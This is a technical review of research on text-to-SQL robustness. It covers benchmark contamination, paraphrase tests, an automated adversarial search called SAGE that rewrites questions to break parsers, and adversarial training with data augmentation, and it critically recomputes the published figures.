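Researchers published Spider in 2018, and its questions and gold queries have been public for years. If a model's training data included a question with its query, which is called contamination, the model may reproduce the query from memory. Its score would then drop when the question was reworded. That drop would show that the score on the original questions was too high, not that the model handles new wording badly.

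In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this. They reasoned that accuracy should fall as a paraphrase moves further from the original, and fall most on the oldest benchmarks. They had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question and ranked them by tree edit distance.

To compute that distance, a program first turns each sentence into a tree in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. Here are the trees for "which rivers flow through ohio" and "which rivers cross ohio":

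```
flow                 cross
├─ rivers            ├─ rivers
│  └─ which          │  └─ which
└─ through           └─ ohio
   └─ ohio
```

The distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. Here it is two, because one must replace "flow" with "cross" and delete "through". Moving "through ohio" to the front of the sentence takes four changes even though the words stay the same, so the measure is more sensitive to sentence structure than to vocabulary.

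The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, two open models from OpenAI and two Llama models. Besides Spider and BIRD, they used SParC and CoSQL, which contain conversations with a database. In each conversation, they paraphrased only the last question.

| Benchmark | Released | What happened to accuracy | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | fell from the closest paraphrase on; losses above 10–15 points at ranks 8–10 | −0.89 |
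| SParC | June 2019 | steady or slightly up at first, falling from rank 4 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | small gains at first, falling from about rank 6 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | close to zero change at all ranks | −0.35 |

The last column is Kendall's τ, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It compares every pair of ranks. A pair is concordant if the more distant paraphrase has the better result and discordant if it has the worse one. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs among $n$ ranks,

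$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n(n-1)}$$

Suppose accuracy changes by −2, −1, −4, −5 and −7 points at five successive ranks. Only one of the ten pairs of ranks, the first and second, is concordant, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. Ten ranks give 45 pairs, so o3-mini's τ of −0.91 on Spider means that accuracy was lower at the more distant rank in 43 of them.

Kendall's τ measures how consistent a decline is, not how large. A model would have a τ of −1 whether it lost a tenth of a point or five points at each rank. On BIRD, τ was negative for all six models, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only one.

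### What else separates Spider from BIRD

Safarzadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations. Distant paraphrases were not much longer than close ones. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. In the several failures they inspected, the paraphrases still named the right tables and columns. They argue that if models simply coped badly with rewording, accuracy should fall similarly on every benchmark, but it hardly changed on BIRD, which has the most complex queries.

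They also used Llama 4 Maverick instead of GPT-5 to write the Spider paraphrases. Performance still declined, by an amount they call comparable, but at rank 10 the three models they tested lost only 6.2 to 8.0 points, noticeably less than with GPT-5's paraphrases. Memorization of the original wording can't explain that gap, since both sets started from the same questions. The two sets of paraphrases must differ in difficulty or in how well they keep the meaning.

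The Spider results also fit poorly with their definition of contamination, which calls for unusual stability when the wording changes a little and a sharp fall when it changes a lot. SParC and CoSQL roughly show that pattern, but on Spider, supposedly the most contaminated benchmark, accuracy fell noticeably from the first rank. The models might remember Spider's exact wording, but if both stability and immediate losses count as signs of memory, almost any result would count as evidence of contamination.

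The table has fewer independent points for the time trend than it appears to, because SParC and CoSQL are extensions of Spider, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* notes. The comparison is therefore between one family of benchmarks from 2018–19 and one from 2023. The two conversational sets also keep the earlier questions in their original wording, which could reduce the effect of a close paraphrase even without contamination.

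BIRD's annotation errors, which set it apart from Spider, could by themselves hide the losses. As noted earlier, an audit found errors in over half of a BIRD sample, including ambiguous questions and wrong gold queries. If a question and its gold query disagree, a parser that follows the question is marked wrong. The paraphraser saw the gold query, so its new question describes what that query does, and the same parser may now be marked right. That gain would offset losses elsewhere.

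In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh and colleagues expected questions written from the query to help most when the original questions are unclear. With the new wording, Llama 3.3 70B lost about two points on BIRD, compared with ten on Spider. It did slightly better with the new wording than with the original on BIRD questions that join three tables.

Part of the answer can also leak from the gold query into a paraphrase. For example, paraphrases of one BIRD question used the database's code for a type of school district instead of the type's name. This makes the question easier unless the parser already had the code from BIRD's background hints.

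Contamination remains plausible. Safarzadeh and colleagues cite Ranaldi and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on a newly written dataset than on Spider. They also acknowledge that their own trend is a correlation, and that older benchmarks may differ in difficulty and style. A cleaner test would involve writing new questions for Spider's databases in the same style as the originals, keeping them unpublished, paraphrasing both sets and comparing how much performance drops on each.

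### Could Codex have memorised GeoQuery?

GeoQuery dates from 1996, so its age makes it more likely than Spider to be contaminated. Its SQL queries came later, but the cleaned-up version by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues appeared in 2018, three years before Codex. OpenAI trained Codex on source code from GitHub, where researchers often share datasets of this kind. The query split does not prevent contamination, because it controls which examples go into the prompt, not what was in Codex's training data.

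If Codex did remember some of the gold queries, its standard accuracy and its losses are both inflated. The results are only weak evidence that it did. Zero-shot, Codex lost 3.3 points to typos and 25.3 to QuillBot's rewriting, which resembles the pattern that *SPENCE* associates with contamination. But any parser would probably lose more when the question changes more.

Other results are evidence against word-for-word memorization. Codex answered only 57% of the original questions correctly without examples, and reached 85% with examples that could not share a template with the test question. The earlier version of Codex that Rajkumar and colleagues tested also queried a table named "border". A model reproducing GeoQuery's gold queries would have used the real name, "border_info". Codex may still have memorized some of the questions.

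Memorization is a greater risk when the study is repeated on a current model, because GeoQuery has been public for another few years. Researchers can check for it with little work by writing a few dozen new questions for the same database and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the published ones. If the two accuracies are close before any rewording, memorization probably explains little of the drop in accuracy afterwards.

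### An attack that searches

The studies above fixed their paraphrases before they tested a model. An attacker can instead keep trying until something fails. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, built a program called SAGE that does this automatically. It begins with the questions that a target model answers correctly and goes through these steps for each of them:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the question and proposes three hypotheses about what might confuse the target. For the Missouri question, one might be that Missouri is both a state and a river.
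2. SAGE looks up the five most relevant lessons from earlier failures. Qwen then changes one part of the input in line with the hypothesis. It can rewrite the question and its hints, the descriptions of the columns that the query needs, or the descriptions of other columns.
3. Qwen, now acting as a checker, judges whether the gold query is still correct. SAGE discards the input if the answer is no.
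4. The target model writes a query for the changed input, and SAGE compares its result with the reference answer.
5. If the result is wrong, Qwen summarises the cause in general terms and SAGE stores the lesson, merging it with any near-duplicate.

Hypotheses that have not produced a failure go into the next round, with a maximum of three rounds. Wang, Chi and colleagues initially filled the store of lessons with weaknesses already known from Dr.Spider, Spider-Syn and a third benchmark with altered tables.

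The three open models attacked on BIRD were Gemma-3, which is general-purpose; OmniSQL, which is specialised in SQL; and Inf-rl-Qwen, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning.

| Target | Accuracy before | Correct answers broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 53.7% | 84.5% | 8.3% |
| OmniSQL (32B) | 63.2% | 77.5% | 14.2% |
| Inf-rl-Qwen (32B) | 70.5% | 69.0% | 21.9% |

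SAGE never retries the questions that the target first got wrong, so the columns obey a simple rule. If $s$ is the accuracy before the attack and $v$ the share of correct answers broken, the accuracy afterwards must be

$$s\,(1 - v)$$

All three rows satisfy the rule. On Spider, SAGE broke between 48% and 66% of the correct answers, but some of those figures do not fit the rule. Gemma-3's accuracy was 81.5% before the attack, and SAGE broke 66.3% of its correct answers. That implies an accuracy of 27.5% after the attack, but the published figure is 12.4%. The BIRD results are therefore safer to use.

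SAGE can also alter the column descriptions, so most of this is not ordinary rewording. When Wang, Chi and colleagues let it change only the question and its hints, it still turned 73.8% of Gemma-3's correct answers on BIRD into wrong ones. The figure was 51.2% when it changed only the descriptions of needed columns, and 48.1% when it changed only those of the other columns.

### One wording against twenty-one

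The 74% is the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. It is not directly comparable to the 13% of correct answers that Llama 3.3 70B lost on Spider, which is the net loss on an average paraphrase.

In the first round, SAGE tries each of the three hypotheses on one part of the input. In the second and third rounds it tries each of them on all three parts. That allows $3 + 9 + 9 = 21$ changed inputs per question. If every attempt had the same chance $q$ of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts would be

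$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A parser that fails on only 5% of changed inputs would then fail at least once in 21 attempts on 66% of questions. When SAGE may change only the question, it has nine attempts, which would break 71% of questions with $q$ at 13%, close to the 74% for Gemma-3. Real attempts are not independent, and the models and benchmarks differ, so the agreement is partly luck. But it shows that similar parsers can have both a moderate loss on one paraphrase and a very high failure rate under a search.

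The number of attempts also makes it harder to tell whether SAGE learns. Wang, Chi and colleagues compare it with a version that uses only the fixed list of known weaknesses. That version broke 54.1% of Gemma-3's correct answers on BIRD, and SAGE's results after one round are identical to it in every column. The fixed version apparently stopped after one round, so SAGE's lead of 30 points may come from its 18 extra attempts. SAGE's third round broke 43% of the remaining questions, compared with 40% in the second, although both rounds allow nine attempts and the remaining questions should be harder. The increase may be a sign of learning, but it is small enough to be chance.

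The models also seem to have run at their default settings, which usually include some randomness. A model asked the same question 21 times can therefore fail at least once even if the question never changes. Wang, Chi and colleagues do not report repeating the original question, so it is unclear how many of the failures would have occurred without any changes to the question.

A test on GPT-4o suggests that the search finds harder inputs than ordinary paraphrasing. The test was limited to one round to save money. It used lessons from the attack on Gemma-3 and broke 65.8% of GPT-4o's correct answers. If that round followed the usual rules, it made at most three attempts per question, and three independent attempts with a 13% success rate each would break only 34%.

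Estimating how often ordinary users will get a wrong answer requires a fixed set of realistic paraphrases. A search is better for finding faults to fix, and it suits cases where someone is trying to make the parser fail. Wang, Chi and colleagues also used search output as training data. The results of two searches are comparable only if both allow the same number of attempts.

### How far to trust the automatic check

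Errors in the meaning check matter more in a search. If the checker misses a change in meaning, the target's correct answer to the new question counts as a failure, and SAGE stops there. SAGE makes such errors more likely by instructing the model that rewrites questions to add "more contextual framing, ambiguity, or reasoning cues" while keeping the meaning. An ambiguous question can have a second reading that is just as reasonable as the gold query's.

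In one of two tests of the checker, Wang, Chi and colleagues had three graduate-level annotators who knew text-to-SQL judge 100 changed inputs from the Gemma-3 attack. The checker's reported accuracy against their majority verdict was 89.3%, but agreement on 100 cases should be a whole percentage. The figure fits 268 out of 300, so it may be an average over the separate annotators. It also doesn't separate wrongly rejected inputs from wrongly accepted ones, and only the wrongly accepted ones inflate the results.

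The other check addresses that mistake directly. GPT-5.1 reviewed 2,000 inputs that the checker had accepted and agreed with the checker on 93.2% of them. Agreement was 96.5% when SAGE had changed only the question, and 87.4% when it had changed the descriptions of columns that the query uses.

These rates are per input, so the chance of at least one bad input grows with each attempt in a search. Suppose that GPT-5.1 was right each time it disagreed, and that a perfect parser always answers the question as written. With 6.8% bad inputs and 21 independent attempts, the parser would receive at least one bad input on 77% of questions, and SAGE could report it as broken on all of them. For changes to the question alone, with 3.5% bad inputs and nine attempts, the share is 27%. Both figures are on the high side, because bad inputs tend to fall on the same questions and some leave the result unchanged.

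Bad inputs therefore can't account for the whole 74%, though they could account for a good part of it. Examining a random sample of the inputs that broke the target would measure their share directly. Both checks instead sampled changed inputs in general, and bad inputs should be more common among those that broke the target.

### Models released in 2026

A search found no tests of the strongest 2026 models on reworded questions, although researchers do use these models for text-to-SQL. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with several other models on one astronomy database, but it groups results by the difficulty of the query and the method of generating it, not by how the question is worded. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, which covers work up to March 2026, still lists the 2025 SQL2NL study as its example of a robustness evaluation.

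*SPENCE* tested OpenAI's two open models from August 2025, the latest models for which any of these studies reports a loss of accuracy on paraphrases. For Gemini 3 Pro, the studies give only the figures on structure. It kept its usual query far more often than the smaller models did. This would be consistent with greater robustness, but GPT-5-mini could be equally accurate while writing its queries in many different ways.

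Higher accuracy on the original questions would not show that a newer model is more robust to rewriting either. Llama 3.1 405B started 2.4 points above Llama 3.3 70B on Spider, but both lost ten points. On GeoQuery, Codex's standard accuracy rose by 27 points as examples were added, but its loss from rewriting stayed above 20 points. A newer model may do better, but showing that would require testing it on rewritten questions.

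## Training the model on perturbed questions

The owner of a parser can train an existing model on reworded questions instead of waiting for a more robust one. This is a form of adversarial training, which updates a model's parameters on perturbed inputs so that it learns to handle them. Zhuo and colleagues considered adversarial training infeasible for a model as large as Codex because it requires too much computing power and too many labelled questions. Both have become cheaper since 2023, but there is still little evidence on how well such training works for text-to-SQL.

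### The worst wording in a permitted set

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a parser, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the gold query:

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log P(y \mid x, \mathcal{T}; \theta)$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each question instead of the original:

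$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x,y)} L(\theta; x', y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the permitted version $x'$ of each question on which the parser does worst. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the parser does better on these versions, on average over the training pairs. In practice, a training program alternates between the two, searching for a bad version of a question and updating the parameters before moving on to the next question.

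The set $S(x,y)$ has to exclude changes in meaning. Huang, Li and colleagues define it in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* as

$$S(x,y) = \{x' \in B(x) : o(x') = y\}$$

where $B(x)$ contains every version that the perturbation methods can produce and $o$ is an ideal parser, one that always returns the correct logical form. Without the condition $o(x') = y$, the search could turn a question about Missouri into one about Kansas, and training would teach the parser to confuse the two states. Nobody has an ideal parser, so a similarity score or a human judge has to stand in for it.

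The set of perturbed questions is also hard to search because words are discrete. A program can change an image's pixel values by tiny amounts, and the gradient of the classifier's loss gives the direction that increases the loss fastest. In a question, the program has to try whole replacements, such as "lake" for "river". If each word in a ten-word question has 20 possible substitutes, there are $21^{10}$ versions, or about 17 trillion. Even with exactly two substitutions there are 18,000, and each one has to be run through the parser and checked for its meaning.

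### Gradient steps on word embeddings

One way around this problem is to change the numbers that represent the words. A neural parser turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. Embeddings can change by small amounts just as pixels can. The Fast Gradient Method (FGM) uses a single step:

1. The program runs the parser on the original question and computes the loss.
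2. It computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings $e$.
3. It shifts the embeddings a short distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, by $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
4. It computes the loss again at $e + r$ and updates the parameters to lower it.

For a small shift $r$, the loss changes by approximately $g \cdot r$, where $g$ is the gradient. For a fixed shift length, this change is largest when $r$ points the same way as $g$. Suppose a one-word question has a two-number embedding and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the shift has length $\epsilon = 0.1$, the one that raises the loss most is (0.06, 0.08), and the loss rises by about $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

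The gradient changes as the embeddings move, so one step may miss the worst point. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$e_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(e_k + \alpha\, \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert}\right)$$

If a step moves the embeddings more than $\epsilon$ from their original values, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns them to the nearest point within that distance. The program then updates the model's parameters at the last point it reached.

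Neither method produces a question that anyone could type, because the shifted embedding usually matches no word. The number and order of the words also stay the same, so a small shift cannot turn "what state is the largest in population" into "state with the largest population", although both need the same query.

Data augmentation changes the text of the questions rather than their embeddings. The tester perturbs questions with methods like those described earlier, pairs each new version with the original's gold query, adds the pairs to the training data and trains as usual. The parser learns from whatever versions these methods produce, without a search for the worst case, but it sees real sentences, including ones with missing or reordered words.

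### How three small parsers did before training

Huang and colleagues compared all three methods on parsers that predate large language models. Their Seq2Seq parser translates a question into a logical form word by word. Coarse2Fine drafts an outline of the logical form and then fills in the details, while TranX uses a grammar to rule out invalid output. The benchmarks were GeoQuery, with 600 training and 280 test questions; Jobs, about job listings, with 500 and 140; and ATIS, about flights, with 4,434 and 448. Accuracy was the share of outputs that exactly matched the gold logical form.

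They trained each parser on the original questions and then tested it on six kinds of change. Four were small edits to words: inserting, deleting or replacing function words such as "the" and "of", and replacing content words. The other two were reordering and back translation, which translates a question into Russian, French or Japanese and back into English. Three crowdworkers judged each question from the riskier methods, and Huang and colleagues kept those that at least two judged to have the same meaning. The table shows GeoQuery accuracies in percent, before and after the change:

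| Change | Seq2Seq | Coarse2Fine | TranX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function word inserted | 85.6 → 80.5 | 87.6 → 85.2 | 86.0 → 81.7 |
| Function words replaced | 85.3 → 78.4 | 87.0 → 82.3 | 84.2 → 79.0 |
| Function word deleted | 85.3 → 82.3 | 85.7 → 72.6 | 85.7 → 72.6 |
| Content word replaced | 85.7 → 65.0 | 87.4 → 70.9 | 86.4 → 66.1 |
| Back translation | 85.9 → 48.7 | 86.9 → 56.3 | 85.4 → 41.1 |
| Reordering | 90.1 → 29.8 | 90.8 → 48.9 | 93.6 → 41.1 |
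| All questions together | 85.5 → 72.6 | 87.2 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 72.4 |

The starting accuracies differ from row to row because each row covers only the questions whose perturbed versions passed the check. Coarse2Fine and TranX have identical figures for deletion, which may be a copying error.

The other benchmarks show the same pattern. Over all questions, the parsers lost between 4 and 11 points on Jobs and between 10 and 14 on ATIS. They lost at least 19 points in every case under back translation and at least 23 under reordering. In one small edit, "major" became "main" in a question about the major rivers in Ohio, and all three parsers left out the condition that the river must be major. They had apparently learned to connect that condition only with the word "major".

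### What training changed

Huang and colleagues took a random 20% of the training questions and perturbed them with each of the six methods. If each method made one version of each selected question, it produced 120 new questions for GeoQuery and about 887 for ATIS. They added the six sets to the training data separately and then all together.

The added questions improved every measure of robustness, and all three parsers benefited. The gains were largest on back translation, reordering and word substitution, the changes that had done the most damage. FGM and PGD hardly helped, except with perturbation accuracy on Jobs. Huang and colleagues conclude that shifts in the embeddings do not capture how people reword a question, which fits the fact that such shifts can't add, remove or reorder words.

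Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Huang and colleagues also tried an older augmentation method, which joins two random training examples into one longer example, and it didn't significantly improve standard or robust accuracy. However, the same six methods produced the perturbed questions for both training and testing, so the parsers may have learned to handle wording typical of a translation program without getting better at paraphrases written by people.

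Huang and colleagues report the largest gain in what they call the success rate of a black-box attack, but this measure is also hard to interpret. It is the share of questions the parser gets wrong among the perturbed questions on which its loss is higher than on the originals. Training changes the loss and therefore which questions are counted, so the rates before and after training apply to different sets of questions.

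Nobody checked the perturbed training questions for meaning. Crowdworkers rejected 39% of the reordered test questions, and at that rate about 47 of the 120 reordered training questions for GeoQuery would be unsuitable. The parsers still improved, which is encouraging.

### Was standard accuracy unharmed?

Adversarial training often makes image classifiers worse on ordinary inputs, so Huang and colleagues also tested the retrained parsers on the original questions. Their t-tests showed no significant improvement from the added questions, and they conclude that the training at least did no harm. That does not follow, because a test that finds no improvement may be looking at a loss. The accuracies on ATIS, in percent, include several losses:

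| Training data or method | Seq2Seq | Coarse2Fine | TranX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 73.9 | 86.2 | 79.9 |
| FGM | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| PGD | 80.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| All six kinds of perturbed question | 74.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Function word inserted | 67.2 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| Function words replaced | 76.5 | 78.1 | 85.7 |
| Function word deleted | 76.9 | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| Content word replaced | 76.1 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
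| Back translation | 76.2 | 84.7 | 77.4 |
| Reordering | 75.7 | 84.8 | 77.7 |

When Coarse2Fine was retrained with all six kinds of perturbed question, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.2%, or from 386 correct answers to about 359. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the retrained parser had corrected all 62 of its earlier errors and made 89 new ones, which is the least favourable case for McNemar's test, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

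Coarse2Fine fell to 62.6% with content-word substitution alone. Wrong labels could be part of the reason, because a substitute can change the question's meaning. But crowdworkers rejected only 17% of such questions in the test sets. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 5,300 training questions would have been faulty, which seems too few to cause a 24-point drop. A training run that went wrong is at least as likely a cause, and Huang and colleagues describe no repeated runs.

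The two substitution rows are also odd because the figure near 85% belongs to TranX. In the other four rows with a single kind of change, Coarse2Fine scores about 85% and TranX about 78%. Huang and colleagues may have swapped the two columns in the substitution rows. If so, the 62.6% belongs to TranX, which then lost 17 points, and Coarse2Fine lost almost nothing from substitution alone. Coarse2Fine would still fall to 80.2% with all six kinds of question.

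Across the nine combinations of parser and benchmark, training on all six kinds of perturbation changed standard accuracy by almost zero on average. Accuracy rose in six combinations and fell in three, and on GeoQuery no parser moved by more than about a point. Retraining therefore doesn't usually lower standard accuracy, but it can, so anyone who retrains a parser should test it again on ordinary questions.

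### What stood in the way for Codex

Adversarial training was harder to apply to Codex than to these parsers, partly because OpenAI did not release the model's parameters, which are needed to compute the gradients that FGM and PGD use. A provider can let customers fine-tune a model without releasing it, but this would permit only data augmentation, not gradient steps on embeddings. Researchers can now avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, such as one from the Llama or Qwen family.

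Another obstacle was size. Zhuo and colleagues put Codex at 175 billion parameters and do not estimate the cost of training it, but a rough calculation is possible. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and the optimiser's running averages. That gives

$$175 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 2.8 \text{ terabytes}$$

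which would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, before any room for intermediate results.

The computation itself is less of a problem. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two produce the output, two carry the gradient back towards the input, and two compute the gradient for the parameters. An extra gradient step on the embeddings needs only the first four. With $N$ parameters, $T$ training tokens and $K$ extra steps, the total is about

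$$(6 + 4K)\,N\,T$$

Suppose the training data consists of 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, training makes three passes over them, and each processor performs 100 trillion operations per second. Ordinary training or data augmentation then takes about 44 processor-hours, FGM takes 73, and PGD with ten steps takes 335. With perfect scaling across 35 processors, the longest run would take under ten hours. The main difficulty was therefore probably getting enough linked processors, though these figures depend on the assumptions.

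Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the memory needed. It freezes each large matrix of parameters $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 8 columns wide and $A$ is 8 rows high, the correction contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The program no longer needs gradients or running averages for the frozen parameters, so besides working space, a 175-billion-parameter model would need about 350 gigabytes and a seven-billion-parameter model about 14 gigabytes. Computation falls less than memory use because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

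Smaller models have also become good enough to be worth training. *SQLoom* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 62.9% to 88.7% on Spider's development questions. According to *Never the Number* (2026), an account of a working database assistant, fine-tuning on tens of thousands of question–query pairs took a few hours on one machine with several GPUs. Low-rank fine-tuning doesn't always work. In *LLMSQL* (2025), a cleaned-up version of an older text-to-SQL benchmark, four small models passed 90% after fine-tuning, but OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model stayed near 78%, possibly because the fixed training settings did not suit it.

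### Labels and checks on meaning

Zhuo and colleagues named the need for labelled questions as the other drawback. Perturbing existing questions only partly meets this need, because each new question reuses an old gold query. For example, a hundred question-query pairs with ten paraphrases each still cover only a hundred queries.

Language models can now generate both the question and the SQL query in a training pair. *OmniSQL* (2025) starts from generated SQL and has a model write several candidate questions for each query, in nine styles that range from formal and concise to vague and metaphorical. A selection step then looks for the candidate that fits the query best. For *RingSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 templates and generators that work on any database. A program fills in a template to produce a query and a stiff but accurate question, which GPT-4o-mini then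 rephrases. This yielded 5,000 pairs for 160 databases.

Generated pairs can also make a model worse. When Sterbentz and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on 5,000 pairs sampled evenly from OmniSQL's data, its average over six benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 49.2%. Training on the same pairs raised the average of a Qwen coding model of the same size from 68.0% to 70.2%.

It remains difficult to check that a perturbed question still matches the meaning of its gold query. A mismatch makes one score slightly wrong in a test, but in training it teaches the model a wrong translation. *COAL-SQL* (2026) has a language model reject generated questions that omit a condition or reverse an order, but the same model writes the questions, so it may overlook its own mistakes. Sterbentz and colleagues used an automatic score for how well a question agrees with its template. Questions written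 from the SQL and the schema alone scored 54 out of 100, and the team's own rephrased questions scored 75, though the score does not measure how many questions are wrong.

Automatic checks are practical for thousands of questions, where expert review would be too expensive. But these studies do not show that the checks catch subtle cases, such as a question that asks for a count instead of a list. A sensible compromise is to have an expert read a few hundred of the accepted pairs and estimate the share that is wrong before training on the rest.

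### Training on the failures that SAGE found

Wang, Chi and colleagues tested whether the failures found by their automated attack, SAGE, could serve as training data. They ran SAGE against Gemma-3 on 1,000 BIRD training questions and collected 1,580 changed inputs that Gemma-3 got wrong. They used these to fine-tune a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with low-rank corrections. The fine-tuning made three passes over the data in batches of 64, which is only about 75 updates.

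| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on BIRD's development questions | 42.6% | 52.9% |
| Accuracy under SAGE's attack | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Attempts SAGE needed per distinct failure | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Accuracy under attack more than doubled but started very low, rising from 67 of 1,534 questions before training to 147 after. Part of the rise came from the model answering more questions correctly before the attack. The share of correct answers that survived the attack also rose, from 10% to 18%. Had that share stayed at 10%, the higher standard accuracy alone would have raised accuracy under attack to 5.4%, so most of the gain came from the higher survival rate. SAGE still broke 82% of the correct answers after training.

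The results don't show whether the perturbations caused this improvement, because they include no control trained on the same number of unperturbed questions. Standard accuracy, measured on unperturbed questions, rose by ten points. The model may mainly have learned how BIRD phrases its questions and hints and what form its answers take, which could also make it more robust.

The untrained model's score also seems low. Sterbentz and colleagues, using their own set-up and a vote among eight generated queries, measured the same model at 56.3% on BIRD's development questions before training. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 ordinary BIRD questions added only 1.6 points in the same set-up. Even the untrained 56.3% is higher than the 52.9% that Wang, Chi and colleagues report after training. This suggests that much of the ten-point gain made up for a weak starting point, though it is not a proper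 control for SAGE because the training method differs.

GPT-5.1 disagreed with SAGE's checker 6.8% of the time. If the same rate held for the training data, about 108 of the 1,580 examples would have the wrong gold query, and the share is probably higher among inputs that made a model fail. Qwen3-32B wrote the changes for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning its style.

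One model's failures may also not be suitable for training another. In the 2021 study, the three small parsers shared more than half of their adversarial examples on ATIS but less than a quarter on Jobs. A clearer experiment would fine-tune three copies of Qwen with the same settings: one on 1,580 original questions, one on ordinary paraphrases of them, and one on SAGE's failures. Attacking all three would then show what the failures contribute. *EvoSchema* (2026) comes closer to this design. It trains each of four open models once on the original data and once with perturbed examples added, but its perturbations change the schema, not the question.

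### Ordinary questions can narrow the gap too

The results of Sterbentz and colleagues contain a comparison of the kind that SAGE's lacks, although they did not set out to make one. They trained four models of three to eight billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes queries and receives a reward for correct results. The training data was either their rephrased template questions or the same number of human-written questions from Spider or BIRD. They then tested the models on Spider and on Spider-Syn, its version with synonyms. Averaged over the four models, the accuracies in percent are:

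| Training data | Spider | Spider-Syn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 66.8 | 9.6 |
| Rephrased template questions | 77.8 | 69.8 | 8.0 |
| Spider's own questions | 77.1 | 69.3 | 7.8 |
| BIRD's own questions | 76.0 | 68.8 | 7.2 |

All three kinds of training narrowed the gap by about two points. Training on rephrased questions gave the best accuracy on both sets but narrowed the gap no more than training on ordinary ones. One point is about ten questions per model, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. Still, a model that handles synonyms better after training on paraphrases might have improved just as much on questions nobody had reworded.

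Rephrasing did help in a separate test, where Sterbentz and colleagues found that models trained on the rephrased questions did better than models trained on the stiff template versions. But the rephrasing was meant to make the questions sound natural. The models did not learn from several wordings of the same question, which a direct test of paraphrase training would require.

Larger gains are possible when fine-tuning raises accuracy a lot. In *ROUTE* (2024), rewording the questions lowered Llama 3's accuracy on Dr.Spider from 70.6% to 56.8% before supervised fine-tuning, and from 83.0% to 72.8% after it. The loss shrank from 13.8 points to 10.2, and the share of its original accuracy that the model kept rose from 80% to 88%. The fine-tuned model was more accurate on reworded questions than the original model was on unaltered ones.

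Training on varied questions does not make a model immune to adversarial search. The OmniSQL model was trained on questions in nine styles, yet its result on BIRD fell between those of SAGE's other two targets. The variety therefore gave no obvious protection, though the three models differ in many other ways.

*Never the Number* reports that some kinds of training work against each other. Adding random noise to the training questions helped the model handle malformed input and users who mixed languages. Standardising certain key words across the training set made its output more consistent but reduced its tolerance for paraphrase. The developers did not replace the rule-based core of their system with the fine-tuned model.

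Safarzadeh and colleagues propose using the questions they generate from gold queries as training data, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends the same. The main results the survey lists for the method come from testing existing models, not training new ones. A search for text-to-SQL studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared a model trained on several paraphrases of each question with one trained on the same number of unparaphrased pairs.

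### Paraphrase training in question answering

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) provides a more direct test, using multiple-choice questions. Two language models paraphrased questions on general knowledge and mathematics, so that each question had three wordings. Choi kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Each training example contained a question and one of its paraphrases, with instructions for the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and confirm that both led to the same option.

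Choi asked each wording with the options in several different orders, which gives an accuracy for every wording. He then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question and averaged it over all $n$ questions. His consistency score is

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right)$$

so a higher score means less variation between wordings. Converted back into standard deviations, which are easier to read, the results before and after low-rank fine-tuning are:

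| Model | Subject | Variation between wordings (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2% → 82.1% |
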